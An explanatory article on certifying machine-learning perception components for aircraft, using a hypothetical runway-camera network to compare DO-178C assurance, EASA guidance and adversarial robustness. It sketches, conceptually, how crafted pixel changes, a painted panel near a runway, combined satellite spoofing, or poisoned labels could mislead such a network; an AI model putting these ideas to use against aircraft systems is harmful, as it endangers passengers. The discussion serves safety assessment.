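# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning components in aviation safety certification

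## How aircraft software is certified, and what an adversarial input is

Before a new airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show an aviation authority that the aircraft meets published airworthiness rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer must also show that the software meets the rules, because computers now run much of the flight control, navigation and cockpit displays. Nearly all of that software consists of instructions that programmers wrote to meet written requirements. The behaviour of a machine-learning component, or learned component, comes instead from training on data. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to give acceptable outputs even on inputs that somebody has searched for or built to make it fail.

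In a hypothetical system, a camera in the nose of an aircraft photographs the runway during the final approach. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline in metres, and the autopilot steers by that number. Manufacturers want functions of this kind. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, lists vision-based navigation and obstacle sensing among the functions that ordinary programming can hardly support.

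### From a hazard to an assurance level

For large aeroplanes, the governing rule is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a European counterpart with the same number. It covers failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, and requires the more harmful ones to be rarer. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a method the agency accepts for showing this (a "means of compliance"), though an applicant may propose another.

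A safety assessment considers the function first and the equipment later. The usual guide is ARP4761, published by SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries. Analysts list the ways a function can fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft. The runway camera can fail in at least two ways. The position could disappear with a warning, and the crew would turn to other instruments or break off the landing. Or the position could be wrong by ten metres with no warning, and the autopilot would steer towards the grass. The severity of this second failure depends on the phase of flight and the weather. On a clear afternoon a pilot would see the error early, but on a rainy night a few seconds before touchdown there may be no time to correct it. The analysts might class the loss with a warning as minor and the error without one as hazardous.

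The FAA sorts failures into five levels of severity, each with its own limit on how often they may occur. The last column of the table gives the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much assurance work the developer has to do.

| Severity | Effect, in brief | Maximum average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
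| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more crew work | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. It is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each would accumulate 6 × 10⁷ hours, so a condition at the catastrophic limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet. The FAA treats the probability figures as orders of magnitude and does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

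These rates apply to failure conditions, not to software, so "Level A" does not mean that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out from records of many pumps, but software does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, it produces the same wrong output whenever the same triggering circumstances recur. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors, which can cause failures but are not themselves failures. The safety assessment contains no reliability figure for software, as Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) point out in *AFE 87*, the report of a joint project of manufacturers, the FAA and NASA. The assessment assumes that the work done for the assigned level is enough to keep design mistakes from contributing to the hazard.

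SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) guides the next step, system development. The silent runway error was rated hazardous, so the camera function gets level B. Engineers then choose an architecture and write requirements for each part of it. They might add a satellite receiver as a second source of position, and a comparison that raises a warning when the two positions differ. Each item of hardware or software then gets its own level, which depends partly on the architecture. An item's level can sometimes be lower than that of the function it serves if an independent item would catch its errors.

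EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as determining that the implementation meets them. The difference matters for learned components because a network can pass verification even if its requirements don't cover small, hostile changes to an image.

EASA recognises the newer edition of the guide, ED-79B, which is the European equivalent of ARP4754B. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still listed as active, recognises the older ARP4754A.

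### What the level requires of the software

Software items follow DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart EUROCAE (EUROCAE's edition is ED-12C). The standard dates from 2011, but its ideas are older. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, trace its scheme of levels to the 1992 edition, and the group that revised that edition was told to stay compatible with it where possible. They also observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives. If those requirements don't cover some kind of input, no later step in the process is required to fill the gap.

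The standard consists of objectives, which are results the developer has to show, along with activities that can achieve them and descriptions of the evidence. It is voluntary, but according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. Most of the objectives concern checking. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel count 43 under verification in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022).

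The checking starts from requirements. High-level requirements state what the software has to do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Traceability means that every requirement has a recorded link to the code that implements it, and every piece of code has a link back to the requirement that justifies it. For example, a requirement for the ordinary software around the runway network might read: "The software shall mark the position invalid if the newest picture is more than 200 milliseconds old." In requirement-based testing, a tester derives cases from that sentence rather than from the code, and would try pictures 150, 200 and 250 milliseconds old.

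Such tests show that the software does what the requirements state, but not whether it also does something else. The developer therefore measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Untested code may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

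A decision with two conditions is enough to explain MC/DC. Suppose the software passes the camera position to the autopilot only if the picture is fresh *and* the camera has no fault. A tester could try the case where both conditions are true and the case where both are false. Each condition has then taken both values and the decision has come out both ways. Yet if the programmer had typed "or" where "and" belonged, both tests would still have passed. MC/DC closes this gap by requiring evidence that each condition can change the outcome independently. Three tests supply it:

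| Test | Picture fresh | No camera fault | Position used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the freshness, and tests 1 and 3 only in the fault; in both cases the outcome changes. The mistaken "or" would let the position through in tests 2 and 3, and the tester would notice. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs about *n* + 1 such tests out of 2ⁿ combinations, so the method is practical for ordinary code. It reveals little about a neural network, because the network's code contains hardly any decisions.

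DO-178C also includes robustness testing, which can be confused with testing for adversarial robustness. In DO-178C, robustness is the extent to which software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Testers feed in values outside the permitted range, corrupted messages, counters about to overflow, or a start-up after a power interruption. For the runway camera, they might send a picture with the wrong size or a future time stamp, or no picture at all, and check that the software rejects the data and raises the warning. The abnormality in each case can be specified in the requirements. A picture that an attacker has altered slightly has the right size, arrives on time and contains only permitted brightness values, so it looks normal to a tester working from the usual interface requirements.

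### The network in the example

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The picture enters as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, so a grey picture of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 307,200 numbers. Each node in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, until the last node outputs the distance from the centreline. A training program sets the weights, rather than an engineer. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's output with the correct answers for a large set of labelled pictures, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats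 this many thousands of times. The developers then freeze the weights. Redman and colleagues concluded that the first learned components in commercial aviation would all have frozen weights.

Vidot and colleagues use runway detection to explain why images replace some of the written requirements. No text or model can define every way a runway can look in every weather, light and sensor state, so developers collect images, possibly millions, to complete the specification. They have to argue that these images represent the component's operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a separate standard for components built this way.

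### Adversarial inputs

Let *f* be the network and *x* a picture on which it gives an acceptable answer. An adversarial input is a second picture *x′* such that

distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) is wrong.

The number ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the searcher allows. A common measure of a change's size is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ε of 2 lets every pixel become up to two grey levels lighter or darker. The output of a classifier, a network that picks one label from a list, is wrong when the label is incorrect. The runway network outputs a number, which is wrong when it differs from the aircraft's true position by more than a tolerance, say five metres.

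Finding such a picture takes the same calculation as training, except that the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error, while training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A simplified network that only computes a weighted sum of its 307,200 pixels shows how large the effect can be. Each weight is either plus or minus 0.0001 metres per grey level. If every pixel moves by one grey level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the reading typically shifts by five or six centimetres. If every pixel instead moves by one grey level in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the reading shifts by nearly 31 metres, enough to take the aircraft off a runway 45 metres wide. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes to a given picture, many of them behave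 roughly like one.

The absence of adversarial inputs around a given picture is called local robustness. For a network that puts out a number, Redman and colleagues write it as a condition with two limits, one on the input and one on the output:

|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ whenever distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

For a classifier, the output must stay the same. Goodloe writes in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that this property has received attention partly because it is one of the few properties of a perception network that people can state precisely enough for a tool to check. Nobody can write a comparable formula for recognising a runway.

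The formula compares the new output with the old one, not with the correct answer, so a network that is already wrong by twenty metres on *x* can still be perfectly robust there. A network that outputs "zero metres" for every picture satisfies the formula everywhere but is useless. Redman and colleagues make this point about any system that is insensitive to its input. They add that a classifier cannot be robust at every point, since the label has to change somewhere between two classes. ε also has to be chosen from knowledge of the application, and neither of the two robust training methods they examined offers useful guidance on it.

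### Four cases and the words for them

People use "robustness" for at least four different situations, and a certifier needs to keep them apart.

Random noise is the ordinary flicker of a camera sensor. Engineers can measure and model it, and nobody has chosen it to do harm. Rare natural conditions, such as a low sun on a wet runway, snow over half the markings, or a scratched lens, can change every pixel by a large amount. They may be scarce in the training images even when they lie inside the ODD.

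An engineer who runs the search just described in the laboratory usually has the network's weights (a "white-box" search), though a "black-box" search that uses only the network's outputs can also work. A picture found this way is evidence about the network, but it may never occur in flight.

An attacker may use the same methods, but has to get the resulting input to the network. A digital attack alters the image data between the camera and the network, which requires access to the aircraft's systems. A physical attack changes the scene, for instance with painted shapes or panels near the runway, and has to work from many distances and angles as the aircraft descends. Redman and colleagues call both of these evasion attacks, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. The definition of external events in the FAA's safety guidance leaves out sabotage, so it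 is not obvious which rules apply to an attack.

The common terms cover these cases unevenly:

| Term | Random noise | Rare natural conditions | Laboratory search | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in DO-178C | No, if values stay in range | Only sensor faults that yield abnormal data | No | Only malformed data |
| Local robustness | Yes, up to ε | Seldom; the change usually exceeds ε | Yes, up to ε | Small digital changes |
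| Adversarial robustness, as Vidot and colleagues use it | Yes | Corner cases and sensor malfunctions | Yes | Crafted inputs; physical attacks are a separate topic |
| Robustness, as Redman and colleagues use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Redman and colleagues defend their broad usage by arguing that a system highly sensitive to variation in its input will be unsafe whether the variation comes from an attack or from nature, so the source is largely irrelevant. This is correct for a mathematical guarantee, since a proof that no change smaller than ε can move the reading by more than five metres covers both noise and attacks. The argument is less convincing for risk, because section 25.1309 limits how often failure conditions may occur, and how often a bad input turns up depends very much on its source. Chosen changes had a disastrous effect on the weighted sum above, even though random noise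 of the same size was harmless, and Redman and colleagues themselves grant that constructed examples are unlikely to arise spontaneously.

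## Where requirement-based assurance and adversarial testing conflict

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its first task was to find where existing standards fail for learned components. SAE International published the resulting report as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and EUROCAE issued it as ER-022. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes the report as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

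SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, later summarized the gap by stating that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its low-level design to functional needs.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises AIR6988 from the point of view of three manufacturers (Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace). None of the concerns it lists mentions an attacker. The closest concern is that unintended behaviour is harder to predict and detect when it comes from data. Adversarial testing looks for this kind of behaviour, but it conflicts with requirement-based assurance at five points.

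### A failure with no requirement behind it

If a search produces a picture on which the runway network's position reading is wrong by 31 metres, the tester has to record the failure against a requirement. The accuracy requirement for a learned component will probably be statistical, for example that the reading shall be within five metres of the true position on 99.999% of pictures from the ODD. One bad picture does not violate that requirement. The tester has no low-level requirement to cite either, because no engineer specified what an individual weight should do.

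The tester's colleagues could write the missing requirement, for example: "For every picture in the verification set, and every change of up to two grey levels per pixel, the reading shall move by no more than five metres." An adversarial search would then trace to a requirement, and finding a change that violates it would count as a failed test. Under DO-178C, a requirement with no parent at the level above is a derived requirement, and the developer has to explain why it exists and pass it to the safety assessment. The FAA seems to favour this route. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has told industry that applicants will need to write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model, including sensitivity, the change in the output when something perturbs the input.

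Camera noise is one way to justify the limit of two grey levels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 grey levels, the most disturbed of the 307,200 pixels will typically be off by about two, and a camera engineer can measure and vouch for that figure. An attacker's changes have no such specification. A person who puts a painted panel beside the runway might change 900 pixels by 100 grey levels each. The panel fills only 0.3% of the picture, but if its pattern matches the signs of the weights, it shifts the output of the simplified weighted-sum network by nine metres. The requirement doesn't cover the panel, because it only covers changes of up to two grey levels per pixel. Limiting the number of changed pixels instead would cover the panel but not the noise. Redman and colleagues consider the largest change to any pixel often the most useful measure for images, but say the choice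 depends on the application.

Setting ε generously has a cost too. For a network that outputs a number, Redman and colleagues also express robustness as a limit on gain:

|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *K* · distance(*x*, *x′*).

Here *K* is the largest permitted movement of the reading per grey level of change. A limit of five metres for two grey levels gives a *K* of 2.5. The weighted sum has a gain of nearly 31, about twelve times the limit. But a network with too little gain stops responding to the runway. In thick haze the runway may stand out from the grass by only three grey levels, and two pictures taken 20 metres apart then differ by at most three levels at any pixel. For both readings to be accurate to within five metres, they must differ by at least ten metres, which takes a gain of at least 3.3. This is above the limit of 2.5, so no network can meet both requirements in that haze. Either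 the limit must be relaxed or such haze must be excluded from the ODD. Both choices affect the safety of the aircraft, so a machine-learning engineer cannot make them alone.

Redman and colleagues also point out that a classifier that passes on one set of examples may fail on a slightly different set built for the same application. The aircraft will photograph runways that are in neither set. When the output is a number instead of a class, a limit on the gain can at least hold over the whole input domain.

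### Counting lines and counting neurons

The main decision in a neural network's code is whether a sum is negative. Processing a single picture runs that decision on thousands of sums, some negative and some positive. Since the decision has only one condition, a single picture is enough to satisfy even the MC/DC required at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues also conclude that one test case can give 100% coverage.

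Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by a network's nodes, or neurons, instead of its lines of code, and Redman and colleagues review the early attempts. Pei and colleagues (2017) defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that a test set activates. They used the network's gradients, which also guide training, to search for inputs that would activate the inactive neurons. Tian and colleagues (2018) worried that such inputs might be unrealistic. They altered road pictures with lens distortion, weather and moving objects, and checked whether a self-driving car's steering angle stayed roughly the same when only the weather changed. They therefore didn't need to work out a correct answer for every new picture, and they found errors in leading driving networks.

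Coverage had some success as an aid to searching, but results were poor for its use in certification, which is to decide whether the tests are sufficient. Redman and colleagues found no research on how the various criteria rank against each other, and little connection to established ones such as decision coverage. Pei and colleagues had compared neuron coverage with code coverage of the software that runs the network, which the reviewers liken to assessing several operating systems by measuring coverage of the program that hosts them. The reviewers also objected that Li and colleagues (2019) gave no evidence for their claim that branch coverage loses all effectiveness on deep networks. The review covers work only up to 2019, so it does not assess later proposals.

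Neuron coverage has a limit that more research would not remove, as the weighted sum shows. The sum has a single node, so any picture that activates the node gives 100% neuron coverage. The altered picture that moves the reading by 31 metres activates the same node, so it adds nothing to the score. Idle neurons are also weak evidence of a problem, because engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network with little effect on its performance.

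One defence of the existing approach is that structural coverage has only ever checked the tests, and that a learned component needs a check on its data instead. The FAA's six characteristics include data completeness, which requires the data to cover the domain of valid inputs. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes numerical indicators of whether the test images span the intended operating range. This is a sensible replacement for structural coverage under natural conditions, since a missing condition such as snow is easy to detect in a test set. It does little against adversarial inputs, which are very close to images already in the set.

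### A rate over normal flights and an input chosen on purpose

Say the developers test the runway network on three million pictures from normal approaches, and 30 readings are wrong by more than five metres. The error rate is 10⁻⁵ per picture. Behind this figure is a sum over all possible pictures, in which each counts according to how often it occurs:

P(error) = Σ P(*x*) · *w*(*x*),

where *w*(*x*) is 1 if the network is wrong on *x* and 0 if it is right. An attacker replaces P(*x*) with a choice. If there is a failing picture within reach on every approach, the attacker picks it every time and the error rate under attack is 1. If there is none, the rate is 0. Both cases are compatible with 30 errors in three million, because the test never looked at the neighbours of the pictures it used.

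The weighted sum shows how far apart the two rates can be. A five-metre error is about 90 times the typical shift from random changes of one grey level, so noise would never produce one in a test campaign. But an attacker can produce one by changing 50,000 pixels, 16% of the picture, by one grey level each.

Combining equipment has the same problem. If the camera and the satellite receiver are each wrong on one approach in 10,000, and the errors are independent, both are wrong together on one approach in 100 million. But an attacker who feeds the receiver a false signal while the painted panel is in view makes both fail together, so the joint failure rate becomes the rate of such attacks. Averaging over successive pictures suppresses isolated errors, but it does not protect against the panel, which is in every picture.

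Durand and colleagues, who worked on an autonomous cargo aircraft at Xwing, set a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for a runway detector. They estimate the failure rate by sampling operating conditions, such as the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. They state that they do not sample pixel values, so the estimate does not cover pixel changes chosen by an attacker. They know this, but think it unlikely that an attack could affect how an image forms on the scale of an airport. They also check the detector's confidence, the geometry of the runway corners and sudden jumps in position, and compare its output with satellite and radio guidance, so an attacker would have to get past all of these checks.

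This answer is practical, and probably the one most manufacturers would give. It still needs a number that nobody has:

P(error) = P(attack) · P(error | attack) + P(no attack) · P(error | no attack).

Testing on normal approaches provides only the last factor. If the error probability under attack is close to 1, the total cannot be much lower than the probability of an attack, however accurate the camera is. Fleet records offer little basis for estimating the probability of an attack. A proof that no input within some distance causes a failure would make that probability irrelevant, but only for changes to the input up to that distance.

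### A frozen network and newer attacks

An approval applies to one configuration, but aircraft stay in service for decades, and attack methods will improve in that time. The natural remedy is to add the images found by new attacks to the training data and retrain the network. Redman and colleagues recommend something similar for any input that causes undesired behaviour in operation, but they caution that retraining a frozen network on new operational data may make it sensitive to adversarial attack.

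A correction to ordinary software changes a few lines, and developers can trace which requirements and tests they need to revisit. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so no old test result carries over without an argument for why it should. Training for robustness also often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Durand and colleagues add that developers must not train on failures from the certification test set, because that would fit the network to the test. The certification team may therefore tell developers only the general character of those failures. By the same logic, developers may not train on failures the team finds by attacking the network with altered versions of the certification images.

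The evidence can need revision even when nobody retrains the network. Converting a network to run on an aircraft computer often rounds its weights, so a proof or an attack result from the laboratory version may not hold for the version that flies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis for any change to the platform that runs the network, to determine which objectives the applicant has to reassess.

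Aviation has long experience with problems that surface after approval. An authority can order a correction or limit how crews use the equipment, and a limit may solve the problem without a new network. In a worked example, Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped their estimation early and got a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, far above the target. They suggest, as one remedy, using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. An authority could likewise bar the camera function at an airport where somebody has found a working attack. A record of failed attacks loses value as attackers improve, but a proof that no change of two grey levels moves the reading by more than five metres still holds when new search methods are invented.

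### Severity without exposure

Two learned components whose failures both count as major get level C and the same 62 software objectives, even if one is easier to attack. For example, one might read pictures of the runway, while the other estimates gearbox wear from sensors sealed inside the gearbox. Anyone who can reach a field under the approach path can put something in view of the runway component, but attacking the gearbox component requires access to the aircraft.

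Severity also depends on which failures the analysts thought of. In their illustrative hazard table, Durand and colleagues list only one failure for the runway detector, missing the runway, which they class as major. The table omits a failure that an attacker may well prefer, in which the detector finds a runway in the wrong place.

There is a good reason to leave ease of attack out of the DAL. If developers could lower the level by arguing that an attack looked difficult, the most optimistic analysis would receive the least scrutiny, and a difficult attack can become easy once somebody publishes a tool for it. For now, the authorities limit the possible damage instead. EASA will at first accept no learned component that includes items at level A or B, and the draft SAE/EUROCAE standard covers nothing above level C, so both would exclude the runway camera, which is at level B. EASA also refuses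 to lower the assurance level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

The cap does not distinguish between exposed and sheltered components below it. A security assessment could distinguish them, but SAE International and EUROCAE have excluded information security from the first issue of their standard. Their committee approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025, and the subgroup's report is still a draft.

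### Is a frozen network just software?

Some standards writers think the special status of learned components is exaggerated. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or "incorrect and not qualified". A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known defects. Durand and colleagues describe their models as deterministic because the same input always gives the same output, and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". But the committee's own statement of scope, in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems.

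Much of this dispute comes from using one word for both repeatability and predictability. A frozen network is repeatable if the flight computer does its arithmetic in a fixed order. Training is repeatable only if the developers also fix the random starting values and the software versions. But nobody can predict from the weights what the network will do with a new picture. Redman and colleagues write that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy even for a fixed network, because people may not fully understand its internal states. That is a reason to doubt predictions of the network's behavior, but not its repeatability.

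An image that fools the network once will fool it every time. This repeatability helps a certifier, because it makes the failure an ordinary reproducible error and makes mathematical proofs about the network's behavior possible. An attacker with a copy of the network benefits just as much, since they can test the image beforehand and know that it will work.

The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. By that standard, a runway network that makes 30 errors in three million pictures is "correct" if the threshold is 10⁻⁵, even if an attacker can defeat it on every approach. Treating the model as ordinary software resolves the concern about randomness, but it does not address inputs chosen by an attacker unless the requirements that define correctness include robustness.

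### Where the authorities agree

Bezzecchi and colleagues see more common ground between EASA and the FAA than the agencies' methods suggest. EASA wants general guidance before the first approvals, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Both agencies have endorsed the concerns in AIR6988 and the AFE 87 report, accept that learned components need new guidance, and are starting with frozen models in less critical functions. They differ over the draft standard. EASA mainly worries that it will arrive too late for European rulemaking, while the FAA objects that it concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA has the better case on adversarial inputs, because an attacker works on the finished model and a well-documented process does not prevent the attack.

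The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

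## What regulators and draft standards ask for

The documents that describe how authorities expect a machine-learning component to handle altered inputs differ greatly in legal weight. Some are guidance, which an authority may depart from, and others are still proposals. The European Union's AI legislation is binding, but for aircraft it mostly binds the people who write aviation rules.

### EASA's objectives for stability and robustness

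The most detailed text is a guidance document, Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. EASA warns that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can still bring its contents into an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a question that the applicant and EASA have to settle.

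The levels in the title describe how much the system does for its user, not its assurance level. At AI level 1 the system informs or advises. At level 2 it also acts, but the pilot can override it. At level 3 the pilot can intervene only in a limited way or not at all. The runway camera would probably count as level 2 because it is coupled to an autopilot that the pilot can disconnect.

EASA writes each requirement as an objective, usually followed by an "anticipated" means of compliance. Three objectives on learning management (LM) deal with disturbances.

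Under LM-11, the applicant provides "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". For this, the developers of the runway network would train it several times, with different starting weights, some replaced pictures or a few wrong labels, and compare the results. EASA treats labelling errors here as fluctuations, but deliberate errors can do more harm. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong by ten metres. The errors largely cancel if they are spread across all airports and fall to the left as often as to the right. But if an attacker puts them all on one airport that supplies 1% of the pictures, and all to the left, the network learns a centreline ten metres too far left at that airport. EASA covers such poisoning separately, under the organisation's information security duties.

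Under LM-12, the applicant verifies that the trained model is stable, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", against "anticipated perturbations in the operational phase" such as sensor noise. The test cases include ordinary conditions as well as edge and corner cases, which lie at the limits of the ODD. A tester could meet this objective with random noise alone. The simplified weighted-sum network would pass such a test, although it is highly sensitive to deliberately chosen changes to its input.

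EASA covers deliberately chosen input changes under LM-13, which concerns "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The tests start with difficult conditions inside the operational design domain, such as snow or fog for a camera. EASA then adds out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the data the model learned from, and "adversarial" test cases, which it defines as "cases that are not based on the requirements but that may affect" the component's expected behaviour.

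This definition is unusual because it depends on where a test came from, not on the size of the change or whether anyone searched for it. Under EASA's definition, a tester who tries an odd picture on a hunch has produced an adversarial case. But if the developers write a requirement that limits the effect of small pixel changes, a search for violations is based on that requirement and no longer counts as adversarial. The search would still happen as ordinary requirements-based verification, and it would have a pass mark. EASA sets no pass mark in LM-13, and specifies no ε, number of attacks or minimum attack strength there.

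EASA calls formal methods "a promising MOC with this objective" (MOC stands for means of compliance) but finds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". A local proof covers only one image and those very similar to it. Even with proofs around three million test images, the next image the aircraft takes, of a different runway in different conditions, will almost certainly fall outside the regions covered. LM-12 calls for coverage of the whole ODD, so local proofs would need to be supplemented by an argument about the images between those regions.

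The agency also suggests using the same tools to attack the network. An optimisation method such as mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear equations together with yes-or-no choices, can "mimic an adversary searching for an input". The developers would add the inputs it finds to their training data and retrain the network. But the retrained network is a new model, so they would have to repeat the work under LM-12 and LM-13. They would also have to keep the certification test pictures out of this process, for the reason Durand and colleagues gave.

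EASA only partly specifies how much testing is enough. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. Stability tests have to cover the whole ODD, and performance tests all pairs of ODD parameters. Covering all pairs is easy to plan for. Five parameters, such as visibility, sun angle, runway surface, distance and glide slope, with four values each, give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones contain all 160 pairs of values. EASA offers no comparable coverage measure for adversarial cases. It expected its research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, to refine the means of compliance for LM-13.

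### The version that flies

Developers convert the trained network so that it can run on the aircraft's computer, and EASA calls the result the inference model. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks for this model in nearly the same words. However, the test cases listed under IMP-10 include difficult weather and out-of-distribution inputs but omit the adversarial cases, so an applicant could follow the guidance without ever searching for adversarial inputs to the inference model.

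Another objective can partly close this gap. Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that the conversion has not adversely altered the model's defined properties, and EASA expects that this will need specific methods such as formal ones. Let *f* be the trained network and *g* the version on the aircraft. Suppose a proof shows that the reading of *f* moves by at most four metres in the neighbourhood of a picture *x*, and that *f* and *g* differ by at most half a metre on every picture in that neighbourhood. Then

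|*g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ |*g*(*x′*) − *f*(*x′*)| + |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| + |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 5 metres,

and the flying version stays within the five-metre limit. The half-metre agreement has to hold for the altered pictures as well. EASA also mentions a cheaper check, running both versions on the same test data, but this shows agreement only on the unaltered pictures. And all of it depends on the applicant having listed robustness among the properties to preserve.

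### The limit at levels A and B

Under objective SA-01, which has the applicant perform a safety assessment of every AI-based system, EASA initially does not accept learned components with items at level A or B. It says that operational experience with the guidance is limited and that some "challenging objectives" at the highest levels have no available means of compliance yet. EASA does not name those objectives, but LM-13 is a plausible candidate, since the one method that EASA calls promising for it works only locally. The agency intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no correct answers, it accepts nothing above level D for now.

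EASA also wants the safety assessment to include a reliability figure for the learned component, which it does not include for ordinary software. The applicant chooses metrics that give an empirical probability for each relevant failure mode of the component. Failures that a tester finds by searching cannot be included in this figure because their frequency is unknown.

If the evidence under the learning objectives remains incomplete, the applicant can add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as an output monitor with a conventional backup system. This may make up for gaps in learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. For example, a monitor can compensate for weak evidence if the applicant treats the painted panel beside the runway as a robustness problem under LM-13, but if the panel is a security risk, the applicant has to meet the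 security objectives IS-01 to IS-03 in full.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 concept paper

EASA's first step from guidance towards regulation was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice to Czech industry, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). In the NPA, EASA responds to the EU's AI Act by proposing "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, along with means of compliance and guidance material. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers data-driven systems at AI levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second NPA in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

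EASA had not published the second NPA by September. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first had closed in March and that EASA still had to publish its responses. Until the second proposal becomes law, the specifications remain separate from the regulations EASA uses to approve aircraft.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposal, EASA confirms that it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first and will not allow safety-related ones to keep learning in operation. Both limits carry over from the Concept Paper. The agency's public wording on robustness is less detailed than in Issue 02. It describes structured processes for "verifying performance and robustness" and lists the difficulties the proposal addresses: unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, performance that varies over time,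 and data from outside the intended operational domain. The last of these matches the out-of-distribution cases in LM-13, but no item on the list matches the adversarial cases.

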